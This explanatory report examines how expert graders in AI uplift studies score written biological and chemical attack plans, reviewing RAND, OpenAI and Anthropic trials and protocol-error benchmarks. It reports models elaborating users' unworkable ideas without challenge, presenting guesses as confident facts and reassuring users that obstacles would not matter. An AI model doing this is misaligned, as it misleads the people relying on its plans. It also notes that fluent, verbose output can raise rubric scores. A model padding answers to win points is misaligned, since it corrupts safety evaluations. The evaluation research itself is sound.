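# How well expert graders catch fatal errors in polished, AI-assisted attack plans

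## What do graders judge in an uplift study, and what is a fatally flawed plan?

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model, usually a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The task is one that could help someone cause serious harm, such as planning an attack with a biological or chemical weapon. "Uplift" is the improvement in performance that comes from access to the model. AI companies and governments use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. Because a study can't include a real attack, participants in many studies write a plan, which an expert reads and scores.

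### Two arms, one task and a score

Uplift studies take their design from medicine. Researchers randomly divide participants into groups, called arms. People in the assisted arm can use the AI model, while people in the control arm do the same task with only the internet or older tools. Because assignment is random, a difference between the arms at the end should come from the model rather than from one group having abler people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running experiments on how AI affects human performance, some on harmful tasks and some on ordinary ones such as programming. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 had this randomised design. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

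Some of the trials that end in a written plan are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write. In another, described by Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the research organisation RAND gave the task to 15 teams of three.

Once the plans are in, the researchers pass them to graders. A grader is a subject expert who scores the plans that participants wrote, usually against a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. In the trial behind OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the experts who scored the answers did not know which participants had used the model. Researchers call this precaution blinding. They can rarely blind the participants,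 as Paskov and colleagues point out, since nobody can hold a conversation with an AI system without noticing it, but they can blind the people who assess the results. The researchers then average the scores in each arm and subtract:

measured uplift = average score in the assisted arm − average score in the control arm

If the assisted plans average 6 points out of 10 and the control plans average 5, the measured uplift is one point. It can also be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the word "uplift" a misnomer.

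Researchers define "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND definition, which covers any increase in human performance from AI access, with one from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the concept is too loosely defined to measure easily, and that researchers should derive it from an explicit account of who the attacker is and what resources they have. A gap in a plan that would defeat a beginner may be trivial for a professional, so a grader who does not know which attacker to imagine will have trouble deciding whether the plan fails.

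### Why graders work from paper

Carrying out participants' plans in a laboratory would show whether they work, but doing so could be a crime. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban developing and producing such weapons, and both require member states to prohibit the same acts domestically.

It could also injure people. A few laboratory trials substitute a harmless material for the dangerous one, but a benign substitute may not imitate the dangerous pathway well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns of this problem. Laboratory trials are also expensive. Any trial needs many participants to distinguish a real effect from chance, and a laboratory trial needs equipment and supervision for all of them, possibly for weeks or months if the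 researchers want to know whether beginners can learn a skill. A company about to release a model may not have that long. Participants writing a plan on paper can also choose any route they like, whereas a laboratory would have to stock the equipment for each one.

Many of the practitioners that McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought a written plan was a highly dubious proxy for a realistic attack.

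Nobody carries out the plans in an uplift study, so the grader's reading is the only check on whether a plan would have worked. Anthropic cautioned in the safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview (2026) that a large gap remains between a protocol and its execution, even when the protocol earns a perfect score. OpenAI noted that its own evaluation did not test for physical success. Success also depends on skill, luck and access to materials, so a grader can judge only whether the text itself contains a reason for failure.

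### Fatal errors and fluency

A fatal error is a mistake that would by itself make the plan fail. Anthropic calls this a "critical failure" in its reports. A plan can be wasteful, vague about minor details or wrong about the history of a method and still work.

The distinction matters because a plan can score well and still fail. If a procedure has ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and only the fourth is impossible, the procedure yields nothing, yet a grader who awards a point per step gives it nine out of ten. OpenAI tried to address this by giving participants who missed a basic step no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer, since failure at the basic step would have prevented everything after it. This rule helps only if the grader notices that the basic step is wrong.

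Fluency is how clear, organised and confident a text reads, whether or not it is correct. It was probably once some evidence of a writer's knowledge, since a person who could describe a long technical procedure clearly and with the right vocabulary had usually spent time around people who did that work. Language models weaken that connection. The experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as well-established steps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists "superficial fluency or verbosity" among the ways AI can raise a score without improving the ability it should measure. Fluency bias is the tendency to judge a text more correct, or to miss its errors, because it is fluent. Only experiments can establish whether expert graders have this bias, and how strongly.

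Three kinds of fatal error concern graders here, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to picture somebody following the instruction:

- With an **invented material**, the person goes to buy a product, chemical or instrument and cannot, because it does not exist.
- With a **wrong quantity**, the person can do exactly what the instruction requires, and ends up with the wrong result because an amount, a concentration or a time is too far out.
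- With an **impossible step**, the person has everything to hand and still cannot do it, because matter does not behave that way.

A plan can also fail because it omits a necessary step. Omissions pose a separate difficulty for graders because nothing on the page looks wrong, but a rubric that lists the necessary steps lets graders find them.

### A worked example: one litre of salt water

Suppose the task is to make a litre of 0.9% salt solution, the ordinary saline that hospitals use in drips. One participant hands in this:

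> Weigh out 9 g of salt. Put it in a jug with some water and stir until it dissolves. Add water up to the one-litre mark.

Another hands in this:

> For a stable, laboratory-grade 0.9% saline solution, weigh 90 g of high-purity sodium chloride on a calibrated balance. Dissolve it in 800 mL of distilled water, stirring gently for five minutes, then add 2 mL of Halovance-9 clarifying agent to prevent clouding. Transfer the solution to an open glass beaker, heat it to the boiling point of 150 °C and hold it there for ten minutes to sterilise it. Let it cool, then make it up to exactly one litre with distilled water.

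The plain instruction is correct. The polished one contains an error of each kind.

An instruction for making a litre of 0.9% salt solution might call for 90 g of salt instead of 9 g. By laboratory convention, 0.9% means 0.9 g of salt in every 100 mL of solution, so 90 g makes it ten times too strong. To catch this, a grader must either remember the right amount or know the convention and do the multiplication, and nothing in the instruction prompts them to do so. The number 90 looks no stranger than 9, and the liquid would look right too, because a litre of water can dissolve more than 300 g of salt. A smaller error in the same step would be harmless. Someone who adds 9 g to a full litre of water, instead of topping the mixture up to a litre, gets a solution weaker by well under 1%. The grader therefore has to judge the size of a mistake as well as notice it.

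Halovance-9 is a fictional product invented for this example. A grader could not establish that from chemistry alone and would have to search suppliers' catalogues. Even an empty search is not quite proof, since suppliers often rename and withdraw products. An experienced chemist might grow suspicious anyway, knowing that clean salt dissolves clear in pure water without an added agent. The grader also has to judge whether the plan depends on the product. This plan does not, and a sensible person would leave the product out and lose nothing. A plan in which the invented material was essential would have no workaround. Followed to the letter, both plans stop at the step that calls for the invented material, but only the second deserves to fail for that reason alone.

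The boiling step looks the easiest to catch, because most people learn at school that water in an open vessel boils at about 100 °C at sea level. Could the salt make the difference? It does raise the boiling point, by an amount that a standard formula gives:

rise in boiling point = i × K × m

Here i is the number of particles that each unit of salt splits into (2), K is a constant for water (0.51 °C per mole per kilogram), and m is the number of moles of salt per kilogram of water. Nine grams of salt is 0.154 moles, so it raises the boiling point by 2 × 0.51 × 0.154, or about 0.16 °C. Even the mistaken 90 g raises it by only about 1.6 °C. Turning up the heat makes the water boil away faster without making it much hotter. To reach 150 °C as a liquid, water needs a closed vessel at nearly five times normal air pressure. Both instructions contain a wrong number, but anyone can follow the salt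 instruction by weighing out 90 g, while nobody can heat water to 150 °C in an open beaker.

A grader catches this mistake because the fact is common knowledge. If the instruction concerned the working range of a specialised instrument, anyone who had never used one could miss the same kind of mistake. Real plans span several specialities, and few graders know all of them well. Several of Anthropic's expert testers reported that Claude Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that this impression might partly come from the difficulty of recognising errors outside one's own field. Graders face the same difficulty when they read parts of a plan outside their training.

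The score depends heavily on how the grader reads. Suppose the rubric gives one point for each of five items: naming the salt, stating an amount, describing how to dissolve it, sterilising the solution, and bringing it to one litre. The plain instruction earns 4, since it has no sterilising step. A grader who looks only for the presence of each item gives the polished one 5. A grader who checks each item for correctness takes off a point for the amount and another for the sterilising step, and gives it 3. This grader never has to consider Halovance-9, because no item covers it. A grader who considers whether the instructions would produce a litre of 0.9% solution fails the polished version and passes the plain one.

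### How often graders miss errors, and in which arm

How much a score from a plan-based study is worth depends partly on how often graders miss fatal errors, which is unknown. The usual measure is the detection rate, the share of flawed plans, or of fatal errors, that a grader flags. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans that a grader wrongly marks as fatally flawed, because a grader who flagged every plan would have a perfect detection rate. If a grader reviews ten flawed salt recipes and ten sound ones, and flags eight of the flawed and three of the sound, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 30%.

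An uplift study cannot produce these numbers from its own data, because nobody carries out the plans and so nobody knows for certain which were flawed or which errors the graders missed. Adding a second expert is only a limited check, since two graders who both skipped the multiplication will agree about the 90 g. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, written for benchmark tests of models and not for uplift studies, covers who the human graders were, how they worked and how far they agreed with one another. Such agreement measures only consistency, because graders can all make the same mistake.

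The other unknown is whether graders miss fatal errors more often in one arm than in the other. If a grader scored every plan one point too high, both arms' averages would rise equally and the difference between them would stay the same. But generosity that goes mainly to fluent plans can bias the difference, because the arms may well differ in fluency when only one has a language model to write with. OpenAI noticed that participants with access to its model tended to give longer answers with more of the relevant details, but could not say whether those answers were more complete or whether the participants had just written more down. Blinding does not rule out this bias, because graders who don't know which arm a plan came from still read the same prose.

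## How have published studies graded plans, and what errors did graders report?

The main published trials in which experts graded written attack plans date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and grading methods changed over that time. In the two earliest, by RAND and OpenAI, graders scored plans on broad scales, and an error they noticed only lowered the score. Anthropic then began to report fatal errors separately from the scores. Its newest trials set more open-ended tasks and rely more on experts' overall judgement.

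### Marks for whole plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which 15 teams each had seven weeks, and no more than 80 hours per member, to write a plan on behalf of one of four hypothetical attackers. Twelve teams formed the main comparison. For each attacker, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B" (the researchers did not name the products). The other three teams, all with a model, helped show how much the writers' own experience mattered.

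Eight experts graded the plans, four with a background in biology and four in security. Half of the graders and all 45 people who wrote the plans worked at RAND or at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the graders knew which teams had used a model.

The biologists scored each plan's biological feasibility and the security experts its operational feasibility, both from 1 to 9. A 1 meant that catastrophic flaws made the plan entirely unworkable, a 3 meant significant flaws that needed substantial revision, and a 9 meant no flaws at all. The wording is not quite consistent higher up, where a 6 calls for "minimal adjustment" and a 7 for "moderate adaptation". That did little damage in this trial, because no plan averaged as high as 6 on either scale. The researchers then combined the two averages:

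viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The viability score is the geometric mean of the two scales, which they chose because an attack needs both halves to work. A plan with 3 on both scales gets a 3, while a plan with 5 on one and 1 on the other gets 2.2. An ordinary average would give both plans 3.

The formula lowers the score of a lopsided plan, but a plan with a fatal error can still score near the average. If the biologists gave a plan the lowest score, 1, and the security experts gave it the highest, 9, it would score √(1 × 9), or 3, which is close to the trial's average. One assisted team's plan averaged 1.25 for biology, the lowest in the trial, because the graders found that half short of detail, and confusing or wrong where it did give details. The security experts still gave the operational half 4.5, although the team had based it on mistaken assumptions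 from the biology half. The plan's overall score of 2.37 was higher than those of three of the other 14 plans.

The graders first scored the plans alone, then spent two days together using a version of the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion in rounds. For each plan, the lowest scorer explained their score first, the highest scorer went next, and the others added anything that nobody had raised. Everyone then gave a final score. On average, scores fell by more than half a point.

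Discussion may have lowered scores because graders who had spotted a flaw pointed it out to others who had missed it. Hearing the harshest opinion first may also have pulled everyone's scores down, whether or not that opinion was right. We can't separate these explanations using the trial's results. Mouton and colleagues thought that the graders had broadly agreed from the start, and suggested that future trials save time by discussing only the plans with large disagreements. But then a plan whose graders had all missed the same flaw would never be discussed.

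After the discussion, the assisted plans averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points worse than the control plans' 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the control teams and teams with LLM B did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that they could detect a difference of about one point with a trial of this size, and that they would need a sample ten times larger to detect a difference of 0.22. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

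With so few teams, one odd plan can change the results a lot. One control team used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, and both assisted teams with the same scenario outscored it. Without that scenario, the assisted plans would trail by more than half a point instead of 0.22. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team skilled at bypassing models' safeguards. That team started late, so only four experts graded its plan and they did not discuss it. If discussion had lowered its score by the usual half point, it would have ranked second.

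The trial also gives a reason not to judge whether the model helped by asking the writers. One team with LLM B told the researchers that it had got the information it needed from the model, but its plan then received the lowest score of the 12 main teams.

### Marks for separate tasks

OpenAI recruited far more people, 100 in total, and asked them to write much less. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. Biologists with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while students used the standard version. Participants had up to five hours to complete five tasks in one session, and typically finished in about three.

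Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the rubrics. To avoid giving anyone a complete recipe, its specialists based each task on a different process, so the answers could not be combined into one plan. Graders therefore never saw an end-to-end plan and had no chance to catch one that failed because two individually correct steps did not work together.

An expert from Gryphon scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it gave the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an autograder, a language model that scores answers. OpenAI does not report how often the three disagreed. It also does not specify whether the second expert saw the first one's scores before reading the answers, which could make disagreement less likely.

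Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than biologists without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although the difference in total accuracy would have been if it had been the only test. OpenAI noted that this correction suits most research better than it suits safety testing, where missing a real danger may do much more harm than raising a false alarm.

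According to OpenAI, only an accuracy score of 10 indicates in principle that a participant completed the step successfully. On four of the five tasks, very few people scored even 9, so most of the measured uplift came from answers that were still flawed. OpenAI also counted the participants who scored 8 or more, which it treated as a level of concern. That number was higher with model access on almost every task, but again the increases were not statistically significant.

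OpenAI said the possible reasons its results looked more worrying than RAND's included its different rubric, unrestricted model, larger sample and use of individuals rather than teams. Walsh argued that both trials were too limited to be treated as definitive and were mainly useful for shaping later research.

### Counting fatal errors

Mouton and colleagues noticed that two plans could each score 4 for very different reasons, and suggested that future graders use narrower criteria. Anthropic's trials went further and reported fatal errors separately. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the assisted arm also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans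 against a detailed rubric covering the main steps. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control arm and made substantially fewer fatal errors.

Anthropic contrasted this with RAND's finding of no difference and attributed the change to two years of improvement in the models, which is probably a large part of the explanation. But RAND's teams also had weeks instead of days, and LLM A refused many of their detailed questions, whereas Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards. The grading differed too, and a rubric that covers each main step may show improvements that a single feasibility score would obscure. Nobody has graded both sets of plans under one system, so it is hard to know how much each difference contributed.

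Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) gives more detail about how this kind of grading works. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published laboratory procedure. Graders then marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each a rubric item that covers only whether one specific fatal error is present.

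Unlike a low score on an ordinary rubric item, a failed gate can't be offset by points earned elsewhere. For example, a gate for the saline recipe in the previous section could be "Is the final solution more than 10% too strong or too weak?" The recipe with 90 g of salt fails this gate however many points it earns for distilled water, a calibrated balance and gentle stirring. The grader must also work out the concentration to answer the question.

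The average number of fatal errors in each group was as follows:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average fatal errors (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic found that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two fatal errors, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6, and all but two participants made at least four fatal errors.

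People using Opus 4.6 made one more fatal error on average than people using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic cautioned that trial conditions might explain some of the differences between models, because participants in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later groups had only three. The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview avoids this problem, but it included only 10 people in one group and 12 in the other. Mythos Preview working alone, with tools but no human partner, did about as well as the biologists who used it, so the biologists' expertise may not have removed many fatal errors.

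One objection to averaging fatal errors is that a protocol with one of them fails just as surely as a protocol with ten. On that view a drop from 6.6 to 4.3 changes nothing, since every protocol still fails. The average matters because it affects how often somebody might produce a protocol with no fatal errors at all. Suppose, for illustration, that all 18 gates are equally difficult and that tripping one has no bearing on the others. Then:

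chance of no fatal errors = (1 − average ÷ 18)^18

If participants make an average of 6.6 errors, the chance of a protocol with none is about 1 in 3,700. With an average of 4.3, it is about 1 in 140. Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8, and at that level the chance is about 15%. In practice, a gate that stops nearly everyone would make an error-free protocol rarer than calculated here, while a few unusually able participants who avoid most errors would make it more common. Even so, the calculation shows why a modest fall in the average can matter before any working protocol appears.

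The same arithmetic makes the result sensitive to grader mistakes. The graders recorded 4.3 fatal errors, which may differ from the true number if they missed some or flagged some wrongly. The 18 gates also cover only errors that the rubric's writers anticipated, so a protocol could pass all of them and still fail for another reason.

### Open-ended plans and overall judgement

Writing gates in advance requires a known right answer, such as a published procedure. Anthropic's other trial for Mythos Preview had none. Ten biologists, again with PhDs but no weapons expertise, used the model for up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario they devised. Several outside experts then graded each plan independently.

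Anthropic decided in advance that a single plan would be enough to raise concern if the graders judged it both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, and if the results also stood apart from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. The experts found technical gaps in even the highest-rated plans, and the graders thought the results were in line with those of earlier models. The graders also noted that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

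"Uplifted" means something different here than in a two-arm trial. All ten participants had the model, so there was no control average to subtract, and the graders had to judge how much the model had contributed. That is harder than judging whether a plan would work, because the grader has to imagine what the same person would have written without help. It also means the grader cannot be blind to the use of AI.

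Anthropic also ran red-teaming exercises, in which experts probe the model as an attacker would. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview from 0 to 4 for uplift and from 0 to 3 for the feasibility of the plan they developed with it. The median uplift rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3, and none gave a 4. Most experts worked with the model until they judged that their plan had only narrow gaps. The ratings are useful for showing what the model is like to work with, but they are weak as grades because each expert had helped write the plan they judged.

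Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 no longer included a protocol trial with critical-failure gates, so there is no count of critical failures to compare with the 4.3 for Mythos Preview. The scenario trial now used five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. In a new chemistry trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded the plans from both trials.

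Every plan in the scenario trial had critical gaps when tested against objections, though the teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task. In the chemistry trial, Anthropic reported significant uplift over the control arm. That arm had only three people, so one weak participant would account for a third of its average. Anthropic considered the plans plausible on paper but noted that they depended on unvalidated physical assumptions.

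Expert red-teamers who worked with Mythos 5 rated their own scenarios as largely feasible, whereas no plan in the scenario trial was free of critical gaps. The red-teamers knew more than the trial's team members and may have written better plans. They may also have graded their own work more leniently than outsiders would have. Having outside experts grade both sets of plans without knowing who wrote them would help separate these explanations.

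The result that worried Anthropic most came from a beneficial task, protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to design a strategy. Independent experts rated two of the three non-specialist teams above all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that strategies like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

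All six teams used the same model, so fluent writing is less likely to explain the graders' preferences than if only the non-specialists had used it. It is still uncertain whether the strategies would work. Anthropic acknowledged, as a further limitation of its evidence, that it could not empirically validate the biological designs from any of its pre-launch evaluations.

The system card also gives a small example of how a rubric can mislead. On one automated test, in which the model designs a long procedure without any human participants, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, down from Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers, which often left out small sub-steps that earn points under the rubric, and did not believe the newer model was less capable. Presumably, a less capable model could also raise its score by writing down more of these sub-steps.

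Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialist expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that this was probably right, but objected to how much the decision depended on time-consuming, subjective judgements by a few experts. By their estimate, some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They wanted Anthropic to enlist more experts and let independent assessors examine its unpublished data. They also doubted that slow human grading could keep up with new models.

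With more experts, the result would depend less on who happened to be available, and the panel would be more likely to include someone who knew each speciality a plan touched. A larger panel would help less with errors that most experts overlook. If nine out of ten biologists would miss a particular mistake, the panel's average score will mostly reflect the judgment of those who missed it. The one expert who sees the mistake needs some way to change the verdict, such as the discussion in the RAND trial.

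### Who graded, and whether anyone checked the graders

Some trial organisers have published much more about their grading than others. In the table, "not stated" means the published account omits that detail.

| Trial | Who graded | Blind to arm? | Fatal errors counted separately? | Missed errors measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues: team plans | Four biology and four security experts | Not stated | No | None reported |
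| OpenAI: five short tasks | One expert, with checks by a second expert and an autograder | Yes | No | None reported |
| Anthropic: acquisition plans | Biodefence experts | Not stated | Yes | None reported |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview protocols | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, with 18 gates | None reported |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview scenarios | Several outside experts | No control arm | Gaps noted, no count published | None reported |
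| Anthropic: Mythos 5 scenarios | Outside experts | No control arm | Gaps noted, no count published | None reported |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 chemistry | Outside experts | Not stated | No count published | None reported |

Of the three organisations, only OpenAI reports blinding its graders. The other trials with a control arm may also have blinded theirs, but if they did not, the graders' opinions of AI could have affected the scores. A grader who distrusts language models might search an assisted plan more thoroughly for errors, while one who is impressed by them might judge it more leniently.

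The last column matters more for fatal errors. None of these trials reports giving its graders plans whose errors the researchers already knew, so none can provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for those graders.

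## What errors do language models put into technical plans?

The organisations that graded attack plans did not publish which errors those plans contained. Studies of ordinary laboratory work give more detail about errors because the researchers know the right answer. Some compare a model's protocol (the written instructions for a laboratory procedure) with one that works. Others put a mistake into a working protocol and test whether a model can find it.

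### Missing steps and wrong values

A plan can fail because it leaves something out or because it states something false. For example, a salt-water recipe might never mention adding salt, or it might call for 90 g instead of 9 g.

An omission is often noticeable because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a recipe says to stir until the salt dissolves, but no earlier step adds salt, a reader who works through the steps gets stuck. Some omissions are less obvious. A saline recipe with no sterilising step reads smoothly, though a reader who knows the procedure may expect that step.

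A wrong value, like the 90 g, is easy to miss because the rest of the plan still reads correctly. The step is in the right place, with a number and a unit, and the later steps still follow from it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, describe software that turns written protocols into instructions for people and laboratory machines. To test it, they took working biology protocols from public sources and made one harmful but plausible change to each, producing 2,000 flawed protocols, 500 in each of four error categories. They then asked AI systems to name the category and repair the error. The table gives a salt-water example for each category and the range of scores for seven language models working without the software.

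| Error category | Salt-water example | Models naming the right category | Repair score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | Nothing says to add the salt | 65–80% | 26–39 |
| Replaced value or material | 90 g instead of 9 g | 45–79% | 29–61 |
| Inconsistency between steps | Make one litre, then fill three one-litre bottles | 38–54% | 40–56 |
| Vague instruction | "Add an appropriate amount of salt" | 27–48% | 15–27 |

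Six of the seven models recognised deleted steps more often than replaced values, which fits the idea that omissions are easier to see. The gap was 7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 to 23 points for the other five, which were worse than Sol at spotting replaced values. Claude Opus 5 did about equally well on both. All seven did worst on vague instructions, which are also omissions because they leave a number out of an otherwise complete sentence.

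These scores are for models, and human graders may find different things difficult. Every protocol in the test contained an error, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured, and a model that guessed "deleted step" whenever it was unsure would look good at finding deletions.

Li and colleagues also collected 259 protocols with naturally occurring errors, written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Experts identified the main defect in each, assigned it to one of the four categories and wrote a correction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the seven models, named the right category for 51% of the planted errors and 44% of the natural ones. Planted errors may therefore be somewhat easier to recognise than the mistakes people actually make, so studies that use them could overestimate detection rates. The experts kept only natural protocols with one clearly identifiable main defect, so this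 set can't show how common each type of error is, and it leaves out protocols with several interrelated errors.

### What goes wrong when a model writes the protocol

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) gave models a list of standard laboratory operations and asked them to assemble an experiment. The models repeatedly included unnecessary steps, left out essential ones, and put valid steps in the wrong order. The test probably understates how often models invent operations, because choosing from a fixed list gives them little opportunity to do so.

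*Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) compared AI reconstructions of ten common protocols for reading genetic material with reference versions. Of 100 outputs from ten AI systems, 88 left out information the system could have recovered and 77 added information the evidence did not support, so at least 65 did both. Only 24 had the wrong operation or applied an operation to the wrong target. All 100 differed from the reference in some way, but a difference is not necessarily a fatal error, and one mistake could count in several categories.

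Models have also struggled with numbers and the order of steps. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions drawn from about 27,000 human-written protocols. The models did better on questions about which operation to perform than on those about quantities and settings. When asked to put shuffled steps back in order, the best model got the whole sequence right only 52% of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

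*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test of recent models. It comes from Benchling, whose software scientists use to plan and record laboratory work. The researchers found cases where a scientist had changed a published protocol during real work, and turned those changes into 149 questions, such as why a procedure had failed or what else must change if one step does. Each question came with a rubric based on what the scientist had done. At least two reviewers with PhDs and laboratory experience checked each question, and the researchers kept only those with high ratings.

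Nine models answered every question ten times with access to the internet. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available rubric points, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Always picking the best of Opus 5's ten answers would raise its average to about 75%, but a beginner might not know which answer is best.

The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse where a good answer depended on tacit knowledge, the practical sense of what usually works that scientists acquire at the bench. Singhal, Benchling's president, writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that models give answers that "sound sensible on paper" but miss how experiments behave. His examples are treating a measurement as a result without considering calibration, assuming a sample is pure despite visible evidence that it isn't, and overlooking small changes in physical technique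 that can ruin an experiment.

A model might advise checking salt water with a meter and accepting the batch if the display reads 0.9%. That advice is sound only if somebody has calibrated the meter. The instruction contains no false number, and a grader who has never used such a meter may not notice that anything is missing. Errors like this are hard to classify as either omissions or false statements, because the missing step is a precaution that experienced people take without being told.

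An answer could lose points by being wrong or by omitting something in the rubric. The overall score of 59.2% does not separate the two, so it does not mean that 41% of the model's statements were wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult questions and did not measure how well human experts would do. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested, to grade the answers. When Opus 5 regraded 20 of the questions, it gave the same mark for 81% of the rubric items, and its scores averaged about 6 points higher.

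### What expert testers noticed

The experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic examined longer, more open-ended plans. The weakness they mentioned most consistently was over-engineering, a preference for complicated solutions where simpler ones would work. One evaluator said the model had suggested incorrect technical solutions that "would actually guarantee failure".

Extra steps make a plan more likely to fail, even when each step is reasonable. If every step independently has a 95% chance of working and all must work, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a twenty-step plan about 36%. A longer plan also gives a grader more to check, and some graders may take the added detail as a sign of expertise.

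The experts complained that the model states guesses as confidently as established steps, which also makes its plans harder to grade. A person who is unsure of a figure may write "roughly" or "check this first", so a grader knows where to look. When a plan presents every figure with equal confidence, the grader has to check all of them or rely on their own sense of which ones look odd.

Like the graders of the scenario trial, the experts found that the model tended to elaborate on flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. If a user asks how long to hold water at 150 °C in an open beaker, a helpful answer says that the water will never get that hot. Recommending ten minutes with gentle stirring makes the idea look more developed but no more possible. The user and the model are then both partly responsible for the error, and the grader can't tell from the plan where the error came from.

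A different test of Mythos Preview looks more encouraging. Anthropic asked models about made-up concepts and non-existent research, first asking directly whether they existed and then asking a question that assumed they did. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the models compared and the most likely to push back. But recognising that a theory doesn't exist may be easier than recognising that a real method won't work for a particular purpose, which is the judgement the experts found lacking.

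Some of these problems persisted in Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Anthropic reported that reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors, the kind that turns 9 g of salt into 90 g, and precise-looking figures that were guesses. The model reassured users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then readily revised its plan when someone objected. As a result, users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more errors, while others carried them into their plans.

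A group of science fellows at Anthropic gave more positive feedback. They said Mythos 5.1 pushed back on weak ideas and helped them separate good options from bad ones, although they had to use their own expertise to ask the right questions. Anthropic also cautioned that these problems might be worse in the version it tested, which had no safeguards. Uplift studies often use such versions, however, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

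### Invented references and materials

Researchers have measured invented references much more often than invented materials, probably because anyone can check whether a paper exists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong author, date or other details. It cites a test of 13 models in which 14% to 95% of each model's citations were faulty. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that web search does not remove the problem.

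Invented references often look genuine. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which invented references often paired real authors with fictitious titles. In that study, 18% of the invented references included a hyperlink, compared with 5% of the real ones, so a link was not a sign that a reference was reliable.

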